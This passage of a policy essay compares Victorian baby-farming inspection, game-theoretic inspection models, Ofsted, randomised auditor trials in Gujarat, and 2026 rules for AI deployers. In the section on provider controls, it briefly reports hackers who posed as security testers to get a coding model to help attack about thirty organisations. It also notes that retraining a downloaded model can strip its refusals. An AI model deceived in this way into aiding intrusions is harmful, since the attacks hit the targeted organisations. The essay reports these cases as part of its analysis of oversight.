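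*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for inspectors who sometimes miss an offence. In this example, if the inspector recognises neglect only 30 per cent of the time, she has to visit 30 per cent of the time to keep carers indifferent between neglect and proper care. Neglect rises to about 17 per cent, because she is less likely to be rewarded for each visit. Training inspectors to recognise neglect would therefore reduce it, while a larger fine would not.

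The game assumes that r, the value of a catch to the inspector, exceeds k, the cost of a visit. This was doubtful for a rural authority, whose ratepayers would have paid to protect London's children. If r is less than k, the inspector never visits and carers always profit from neglect. This reasonably describes the towns that ignored the 1872 Act, although the game leaves out ordinary decency, which presumably kept most carers there feeding their babies.

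The claim that penalties make no difference also does not always hold. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. They found that large penalties usually eliminated crime, as did penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime, while intermediate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty again made no difference. Inspectors were certainly rare in London, which had only two, but baby farmers hid their business and could hardly have copied each other as the simulated citizens did.

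The timing of visits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's problem of spreading a few inspections over many periods. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in a year, the carer plans one act of neglect that leaves no trace, and the penalty equals the gain. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in January with probability 1/13. If she has not visited by February, the probability rises to 1/12, and so on until December, when she is certain to visit. The carer also randomises, and offends in January with probability 1/13. Once the visit has taken place, the carer is safe from detection for the rest of the year.

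Regular visits every three weeks would therefore have been a poor way to catch a carer who drugged a baby or left it alone for an evening. The regular schedule was much less of a problem for detecting slow starvation, because a starved baby could not regain its weight in time for the next visit.

### How visits could work without catching anyone

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) says an inspector aims to deter illegal acts and to detect those that happen anyway. The detection formula leaves out deterrence, so it may badly undervalue visits.

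In the simple game neither side can make a binding promise. Von Stengel also gives a result, which goes back to Michael Maschler in 1966, for an inspector who can commit to a random timetable. The inspector uses the same probabilities as before, but the inspected party now obeys the rules while any inspections remain. Suppose an authority commits to a 35 per cent chance of visiting each home in any given month. With a £100 penalty and a 30 per cent chance of recognising neglect, the average penalty is £10 10s, which is more than the £9 gain. A carer who works this out will feed the baby, so the visitors will never find her neglecting it.

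This works only if the penalty is large enough. With a £5 fine, even if a visit were certain, it would cost the carer only 30 shillings on average. She must also believe that another visit is always possible. And it has no effect on a carer the authority has never heard of.

Advice depends even less on detection, because a visitor can explain how to prepare a bottle to every carer she meets without knowing which ones do it badly. Suppose 200 of 1,000 carers feed babies wrongly through ignorance and ten starve them on purpose. An authority that visits a tenth of the carers will reach about 20 of the ignorant ones. If half of those take the advice, ten babies will eat better. At the detection rate of 7.6 per cent, the same visits will catch, on average, fewer than one of the ten deliberate starvers.

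If most bad care came from ignorance, as Lyon Playfair believed, this is a strong case for visits. But it also makes the inspectors' records very hard to interpret. When visitors find nothing wrong, they may have frightened carers into doing better or taught them how, or they may be missing all the bad care. To find out, the authority would have to visit homes chosen at random and compare how babies fared in visited and unvisited homes, much as researchers later did with auditors.

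## Later tests of notification, inspection and paid auditors, 1948–2026

English law now divides the work once called baby-farming into two categories. Someone who takes another person's child to live with her is a private foster carer and must notify the local council, much as carers did under the 1908 Act. Someone who looks after children by the day is a childminder, and childminders first had to register under the Nurseries and Child-Minders Regulation Act of 1948. Researchers have since tested what inspectors' grades of nurseries predict, but the best experiments on inspection come from factories in India.

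### Private fostering

CoramBAAF, a membership body for people who work in fostering and adoption, sets out the legal definition of private fostering in its *Private Fostering Survey 2024* (2024). A child is privately fostered if they are under 16, or under 18 if disabled, and live with someone who is not a parent or close relative under a private arrangement meant to last at least 28 days. Grandparents, aunts, uncles, step-parents and siblings count as close relatives, but cousins and great-aunts do not.

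The modern duty fixes several faults that London's inspectors complained about in 1920. The carer, the parents and anyone else who helps to arrange the placement must tell the council, normally six weeks before it starts. This applies even if nobody is paying, so a carer gains nothing by denying that she received money. A social worker must visit within seven working days of the council receiving the notice, and then at least every six weeks during the first year. The council can forbid an unsuitable placement. But England still has no register of approved private foster carers, and none of these protections can begin until the council hears about the child.

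In CoramBAAF's *Private Fostering Survey 2025*, few notifications of private fostering came from the families or carers. Most came from language schools or from other parts of the councils' own children's services. Sixty-one councils in England and Wales, roughly a third of the total, answered the survey. A language school has an enrolment list and staff who know the rules, so its students are probably the easiest privately fostered children to find. Staff in children's services may have come across the children they reported while working on something else.

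At least some people fail to notify because they don't know the rules. CoramBAAF's *Private Fostering in England*, a notice for the 2026 survey, mentions parents and carers who may not know that they have to notify anyone. In the 2025 survey, 31 per cent of the children had moved to the UK for the placement, and parents abroad have little reason to have heard of the English rules.

Nobody knows how many private fostering placements go unreported, and England has no current national count even of the reported ones. The nearest official figure comes from the yearly census of children in need, which included 2,040 privately fostered children whom social workers had assessed in 2023–24, according to CoramBAAF's *Private Fostering Survey 2025* (2025). That figure excludes children no social worker has met, so we cannot use it to work out what share of placements the law reaches.

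The best-known failure is the case of Victoria Climbié. Her parents in Ivory Coast let her great-aunt, Marie-Thérèse Kouao, take her to Europe for an education. Kouao brought her to London in April 1999 on another girl's passport and told officials that Victoria was her daughter. Victoria died in February 2000, aged eight, with 128 injuries. A jury convicted Kouao and her partner of murder.

A great-aunt is not a close relative in law, so this was private fostering and Kouao should have notified the council. Unlike Amelia Dyer's hidden victims, Victoria was seen by several councils, two hospitals and the police. A public inquiry under Lord Laming counted twelve occasions on which one of them could have stepped in. One consultant attributed marks on her body to scabies. Officials knew that Victoria existed but had been misled into believing that Kouao was her mother, and a mother does not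 have to notify the council that her own daughter lives with her.

Laming asked the government to review the law on registering private foster carers. The Children Act 2004 strengthened the notification rules and allowed ministers to set up a register, but they never did.

### Childminders and Ofsted

The 1948 Act repeated an old mistake by requiring a childminder to register only if she looked after at least three children under five, from more than one household. Parliament extended the duty to a single child in 1968, sixty years after it closed the same gap for children who lived with their carers. Since 2001 the national inspectorate, Ofsted, has run the system in England. The Department for Education's *Inspection of early years register providers requirements for Ofsted* states that providing early years childcare for more than two hours a day without registering is an offence, unless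 an exemption applies.

Visits are now much rarer than in interwar London. The Department for Education's *Requirements for early education and childcare inspections letter from DfE to Ofsted* shortened the maximum gap between inspections from six years to four. Ofsted must inspect every provider on its Early Years Register at least once by March 2030, and then again within four years. Since April 2026 it has also aimed to make its first inspection within 18 months of registration, down from 30. London's visitors in 1931 called on each home about sixteen times a year, or more than sixty times in four years.

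Suppose a childminder neglects a child for six months and, as in the worked model, a visiting inspector would have a 30 per cent chance of recognising it. If the only inspection in four years is equally likely to fall in any month, it has a one in eight chance of falling during the neglect, so the chance of detection is just under 4 per cent. On the old six-year cycle it would have been 2.5 per cent. Routine inspection by itself would therefore find very little neglect.

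Ofsted can come sooner if someone raises a concern. Under its *Early years inspection information for use from November 2025*, it also returns within six months if it grades any part of a provider's work as needing "urgent improvement". Parents are a further safeguard because they see the child every evening. A parent abroad who has sent a child to a private foster carer can't do that.

Ofsted announces most inspections in advance. According to its *Early years inspections frequently asked questions* (2026), an inspector first telephones the childminder and holds a planning call. The handbook in force until November 2025 allowed up to five days' notice for childminders, while nurseries usually heard the working day before. Ofsted can still inspect without notice. The call is convenient because an unannounced inspector might find the childminder out at the park, but it also gives a bad childminder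 time to tidy up.

A childminder can avoid individual Ofsted inspection by joining a private childminder agency. The agency checks her work, and Ofsted inspects the agency. She chooses and pays the agency, so one known to be strict might lose business.

### What Ofsted grades predict

Ofsted inspects thousands of nurseries, and the children who attend them later take national school assessments, so researchers can check whether the inspection grades predict the children's results. Blanden, Hansen and McNally (2017), in *Quality in Early Years Settings and Children's School Achievement*, linked the records of about 1.8 million children to the places they had attended before school. To allow for differences between families, they compared children who had gone to different nurseries and then to the same primary school.

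Children's scores differed little by nursery grade. At age five, children from nurseries graded "Outstanding" scored about 4 per cent of a standard deviation higher than children from those graded "Satisfactory" or "Inadequate", enough to move a child in the middle of the national ranking up by less than two percentiles. Having a qualified teacher on the staff was associated with a difference about half as large.

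The study also found that results varied a lot between nurseries after allowing for the children's backgrounds. Something about the nurseries, or something unrecorded about the families, seemed to matter, and the grades did not reflect it. The study used the grade closest in time to each child's attendance, but four in ten were more than two years away from it, and staff may have changed in between.

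Sammons, Sylva and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing the Effects of Quality in Early Childhood*, objected that Blanden and colleagues' paper contradicted more than thirty years of research showing that good early care has lasting benefits. But Blanden and colleagues had written that quality could still matter, because their results showed only that the usual measures of it predicted little. The two positions are compatible if Ofsted's grade is a poor measure of quality.

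Some direct evidence suggests that it is. Blanden and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sandra Mathers, one of the objectors, and others, which compared Ofsted grades in 1,423 settings with detailed scores from researchers who had watched the staff and children. Average scores rose from "Satisfactory" to "Good" to "Outstanding", but the correlations were weak, and the "Inadequate" settings did not always score lowest. This matters for infant protection, where the authority mainly needs to find the worst carers. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Ofsted judged a whole nursery on many criteria, while the researchers watched a particular room.

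A later study, *Childcare quality and children's educational outcomes* (Blanden, Del Bono and colleagues, 2019), had findings more favourable to the inspectors. It used the rule that a child's free nursery place begins in the term after its third birthday. A child born on 31 December could start a term earlier than one born the next day, although both would begin school together. Parents can hardly control a birthday that precisely, so the extra term was close to random. The sample was 270,000 children who had attended private nurseries and had birthdays near a cut-off.

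Being entitled to the extra term raised a child's chance of reaching the expected level at age five by 0.6 percentage points. The gain was 1.3 points larger if the nursery was rated "Outstanding". Many children would have attended anyway at their parents' expense, so the effect on those who actually gained a term of nursery would be larger. The benefit of the extra term had disappeared by age seven. The published version, *Quantity and quality of childcare and children's educational outcomes* (2022), also found a substantially larger effect in the highest-rated nurseries.

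Some children got more time at nursery by chance, but their parents still chose which nursery. The 1.3 points are therefore good evidence about the grades only if the researchers properly adjusted for differences between families who chose "Outstanding" nurseries and those who chose others. If they did, the top grade reflected something real about the nurseries on days when no inspector was there.

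Both studies used teachers' assessments as their outcome. A teacher can tell whether a five-year-old recognises letters, but not whether someone left her crying in a cot at two. The studies covered nurseries, where several adults usually work within sight of each other, so their findings may not apply to a childminder who works alone.

### Stricter rules and fewer places

Joseph Henley warned Parliament in 1872 that regulation would raise the price of care and leave poor mothers worse off, but he gave no figures. The economists Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao supplied some evidence in 2011. They followed childcare centres across the United States over ten years, comparing states that changed their rules, for example on the number of children per member of staff, with states that did not.

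Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and improved their quality, especially in richer areas. This is close to what Henley feared, although he also expected some mothers to kill their infants, which the study did not measure. Only nine states changed their staff ratios during the period, so the evidence on ratios rests on few cases.

A study of licensed centres cannot follow children whose local centre closed or never opened. They may have stayed with a grandmother or gone to a neighbour no inspector knew about. Average quality in the licensed centres could therefore rise while some children ended up in worse care than before.

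### Whether more visits change conduct

To find out whether visits improve conduct, researchers need inspectors to visit some places more often than others by chance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, arranged this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives the sample as 960 plants in its summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

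Compliance rose only slightly. Doubling the visits also achieved little in the worked model, mainly because coverage was so low. Low coverage cannot explain the Gujarat result, because the regulator knew where these plants were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the random visits were badly aimed.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it thought were dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. They estimated that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

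Even this regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. A council has less information about a private foster carer who has just sent her first notice, unless a neighbour or school has complained about her.

Surprise may also matter less than one would expect. In a randomised trial in Danish hospitals, which Lars Ehlers and colleagues published in 2017, unannounced inspections were no better than announced ones at finding problems. A large hospital would find it hard to change its routines between a warning and a visit. The result may not apply to a carer alone with one baby, who can change much more in an hour.

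### Auditors paid by the factories

The regulator in Gujarat also relied on private auditors. Since 1996, plants with the potential to pollute heavily have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measuring pollution from its chimneys and drains. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

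The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently leaving readings out.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had to follow new rules:

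- The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges went back without warning and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

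The colleges also made secret repeat checks at plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the colleges found 59 per cent of them over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported near-limit readings even for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring one.

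Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported too many dust and soot readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

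Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the new scheme got all of it. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the parts depended on each other. Without the repeat checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors work.

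### What the plants did

The researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution about six months after the last audit to see whether the plants, and not only the auditors, had changed. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance.

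The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. An honest audit exposed these plants to a much higher risk of severe penalties than plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

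The average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had records of breaking the rules.

The experiment gives strong evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks an auditor can make the reports more honest. It gives somewhat weaker evidence that honest reports improve conduct, and only where a plant's operators expect a serious penalty. If the Gujarat regulator could have imposed only a small fine, like the £5 in the Infant Life Protection Act of 1897, better audits might have changed nothing at the plants.

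The new rules did not increase the share of plants that submitted audits. In both groups, around three in ten plants submitted none in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were among them. This happened even though the regulator had a list of factories, and factories cannot quickly move to another district.

A Victorian carer could choose which doctor to call to a dying baby, and his certificate could spare her an inquest, so he was like an auditor chosen by the party being audited. If the coroner had assigned the doctors, and a second doctor had re-examined some of the bodies, the doctors would have had less reason to please her.

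Repeat checks also worked unusually well in Gujarat because an engineer could go back ten days later and measure the same chimney. A second visitor could reweigh a baby and catch a colleague who had invented the first weight, but she could not check whether the carer had left the baby alone the previous afternoon.

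## Registration and audit duties for organisations that deploy AI

The Gujarat regulator at least had a list of the factories it regulated, but hardly any authority has a comparable list of the organisations that use AI models built by somebody else. The European Union plans a partial list. New York City makes some employers publish audits of their hiring software but does not collect the audits in one place.

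### From the model to the job applicant

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications, and the vendor has built it on a language model rented from a larger AI company. The AI company and the vendor are providers because they develop the model and the product. The employer is the deployer because it uses the product in its own work. The applicants did not choose the software and may not know it exists.

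The employer has handed the vendor a task, so the employer is the principal and the vendor is its agent. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents' claims, mentions a US lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, in which the court let applicants pursue Workday, a software vendor, as an "agent" of the employers that used its tools. The court also conditionally certified a nationwide claim of age discrimination. But the vendor also depends on the employer. It may sell the software on condition that a recruiter reads every application before rejecting it, and it must then trust the recruiter to do so.

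| | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests to the model and its answers, if the model runs on the company's servers | What the employer did with an answer |
| Vendor | Scores for applicants to many employers | How much weight each recruiter gives a score |
| Employer | Its own scores, interviews, hires and complaints | The model's training data; results at other firms |
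| Applicant | Her own application and the rejection | Whether software scored her; how other people fared |

If the hiring software gives women lower scores, a vendor that knows the applicants' sex could discover this by comparing scores, but it would not know whether recruiters followed them. The employer could count the women it hired, but a small firm might have too few applicants to tell bias from chance. An applicant knows only about her own rejection, much as a mother who used a baby farmer knew only about her own child.

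A hospital that buys software to read scans gets better feedback than an employer that buys software to screen job applicants. A later operation may show whether the software read a scan correctly, but the employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### The rules in December 2026

| | Duties on deployers | Duties on providers | Status in early December 2026 |
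|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Follow instructions, oversee the system, keep logs, inform workers and the people affected | Test and document the system, and often register it | Starts 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, keep records, offer correction and human review | Disclose intended and harmful uses, types of training data and how to oversee the system | Starts 1 January 2027 |
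| New York City Local Law 144 | Commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, notify candidates | None | In force since July 2023 |
| White House Accord | None | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor, set internal controls | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. The law firm Cooley says the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The new starting dates in the table come from another firm, VdA. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A hospital's scan-reading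 software would normally come under the later date, because it usually counts as a medical device.

When the rules start, deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and report serious incidents. Regulators will be able to inspect without warning. Employers will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and tell applicants if such a system helps make decisions about them.

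The Act's public database will be much less useful for finding deployers. Providers will have to register most stand-alone high-risk systems, and public authorities will have to register their use of them, but private companies will not have to register theirs. A job applicant could look up whether a city council uses a particular hiring tool, but if the employer were a bank, the applicant could learn only that the tool is on sale.

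The Act already bans EU deployers from using AI for ten practices, up from eight before 2 December 2026. Since August they have also had to disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). Neither rule lets an authority find out who is using AI to choose employees.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. It was due to start on 1 February 2026, but the state delayed it to 30 June (Government Technology), and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The old law would have required deployers to take reasonable care and carry out yearly impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new one drops both requirements and relies on disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

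Under the new law, a deployer must explain an adverse decision within 30 days and keep its records for at least three years, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). The explanation should help a rejected applicant learn that software was involved, and the records could help an investigator who already suspects the firm. But the explanation goes to the applicant, so it does not give the attorney general a list of deployers.

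Colorado's AI law applies only if the software "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about employment, healthcare or housing (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). A deployer will therefore have to judge how far its own staff rely on the software. Enforcement may start late. LawFuel reported in June that enforcement depended on the attorney general writing detailed rules, that a court stay was delaying those rules, and that federal law might still override the state law.

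Illinois acted sooner. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since 1 January 2026 employers there have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and must not use it in a discriminatory way.

The White House Accord covers companies that develop models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December 2026 they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

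Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. Even a very good audit of OpenAI's models would not show how a particular employer uses them to reject applicants.

### Why so few employers published an audit

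New York's law is the only one in the table with several years of evidence behind it. The audit it requires compares how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 40 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio complies if it publishes the result and notifies candidates.

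In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and that only 11 employers had published both. The students may have missed notices that employers emailed to people after they applied.

The study could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only in three situations:

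- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the output to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two firms buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score 45 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent, so it needs an audit. The other reverses these weights, so it doesn't need one. Nobody outside either firm can see the difference, and a firm can stay just outside the rule as easily as a carer could by keeping one infant at a time.

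An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private because it disliked the result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The share of covered employers that published an audit would be 100 per cent if only the 18 that did so used covered tools, but 6 per cent if 300 employers used them.

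The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law had apparently changed that employer's conduct, but from outside the employer looked the same as one that was ignoring the law.

The city could make employers' silence easier to interpret by requiring every large employer to file a yearly written statement saying whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why the law does or does not apply. Some would lie, but the city could punish false statements, as the Infant Life Protection Act of 1897 did. The EU's 2024 AI Act places a similar duty on providers, who must register a product even if they decide it is harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules.

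### What the published audits showed

The audits that the students found looked reassuring, since only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but doing so would have been rational, because the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published low ratio could support a much larger discrimination claim.

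By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that over 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, so the gap may reflect non-compliance but doesn't show how common it is. The search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see what had changed.

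In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Many audits also contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit with data on few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead. At least one audit used applicants' scores produced by a random-number function.

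Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem, and affected 83 per cent of the audits. Suppose the example above also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it passed 40 of 150 women and the impact ratio falls to 0.53. If all were women whom it passed, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this rests on an extreme assumption. The figure was 28 per cent if applicants with missing information had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

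The law also puts the duty on employers, who often cannot carry it out well. Most lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the software. The city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

### How the city checked

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and it received few. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

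The state Comptroller, New York's public auditor, tested the complaints system and published the results in December 2025. Three-quarters of the test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, particularly as applicants often could not know that a tool had scored them.

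The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department had recognised about 6 per cent of them, far below the 30 per cent that the worked model assumed for a visitor looking for neglect. The department had chosen the companies from lists of those that had already published audits, so its review could find bad audits but could not identify companies that had failed to publish one. Samuel Babey had the same difficulty in London, because visits to registered carers could not reveal those who had not registered.

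The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were unlikely to find any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But Timko and Schmidt say it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 potential problems. They work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though DLA Piper describes the main findings in the same way.

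Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), from November, says the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The city has had trouble making its own inventory of AI. In August, City & State (2026) reported that a state audit had found the city relied on its agencies to report what AI they used.

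### How providers control their customers

A provider whose model runs on its own servers can supervise deployers without waiting for a regulator. It can check a customer's identity and intended use before accepting them. In its usage policy, it can forbid some uses and attach conditions to others, such as human review of every rejected job application. Once the customer starts using the model, the provider can use software to scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, and can limit or close the account.

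Anthropic strictly vetted customers for its Mythos model. Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June. This is close to a licence, because the provider approves each deployer before granting access.

For most models, providers accept customers more freely and depend on monitoring. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. The hackers had told the model they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the organisations.

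Monitoring works best when the request itself is suspicious. A request to score a job application looks the same whether or not a recruiter will also read the application, so the provider cannot tell whether an employer is following a rule about human review. If the employer uses the model through a vendor, the provider may not know the employer's name. A provider also loses income when it closes an account, which gives it a reason not to investigate a large customer too closely. A banned customer can also try to return under another name.

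### Deployers that download the model

Providers lose these controls when they release an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained numerical values anyone can download. The deployer runs its copy on its own or rented computers, so the provider does not receive the requests and cannot close an account. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the provider cannot directly see whether anyone breaks it. The deployer can also retrain the model, which may remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

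In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese models of this kind (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report found that the models were already widely used but that much of this use was "hard to track".

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with the developers and had paid them nothing. An investigator looking for such contracts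 or payments would therefore have found none.

Companies that run the models in the United States do not have to send their customers' data to China. But the developers cannot supervise how the companies use the models, and the report warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave. The chairs are chiefly worried about dependence on China and want American companies to offer alternatives. If companies could download those alternatives, the American developers could not supervise their use either.

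Controls on hosted models don't always work either. The report says that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, which developers can do by training another model on a model's answers. If the committees are right, some customers used American models in ways the providers did not want, and the resulting models are now available for download.

The deployer is therefore the best source of information about a downloaded model. DoorDash was able to count its model families and estimate that replacing one would take six months. One group of the report's recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running", and an authority could start by requiring deployers to keep such an inventory and hand it over on request. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees got much of their evidence about Airbnb, DoorDash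 and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, from briefings by the companies themselves. The committees had no comparable way to learn about companies they did not ask.

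## Where the infant-care record applies to AI deployers and where it does not

A congressional committee that learns about AI only from the companies it thinks to ask is in much the same position as Samuel Babey, London's inspector, who knew mostly about the carers who had registered. Researchers on AI auditing do not seem to have used the infant-care laws as evidence, so the comparison depends on how similar the two problems are. They are closely alike in having incomplete registers and auditors who depend on the party they audit. They are much less alike in the evidence of conduct available, because a deployer can log what its software does and an auditor can test the software thousands of times.

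### Registers, thresholds and certificates

Deployers with something to hide have the same reason as bad carers to stay off an official list. They should be easier to find in one way, because a regulator could demand the list of paying customers from a provider that hosts its own model, while nobody in 1890 had a comparable list of mothers. The provider's list would leave out anyone who had downloaded a model, and it might name a vendor instead of the employer the vendor serves.

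Auditing AI deployers is harder in another way, because a company may not know that it is a deployer, whereas a carer always knew she had a baby in the house. Its vendor may have added a language model to software the company bought years ago, or a manager may have started pasting job applications into a chatbot.

A carer could stay outside the 1872 Act by taking one infant at a time. An AI law that exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees would be harder to avoid, since few firms would sack people to escape an audit. But it would often exempt firms that can harm many people. A carer with one baby could harm only that baby, whereas a firm of five can sell a hiring tool that scores a million applicants. The number of people affected would be a better threshold.

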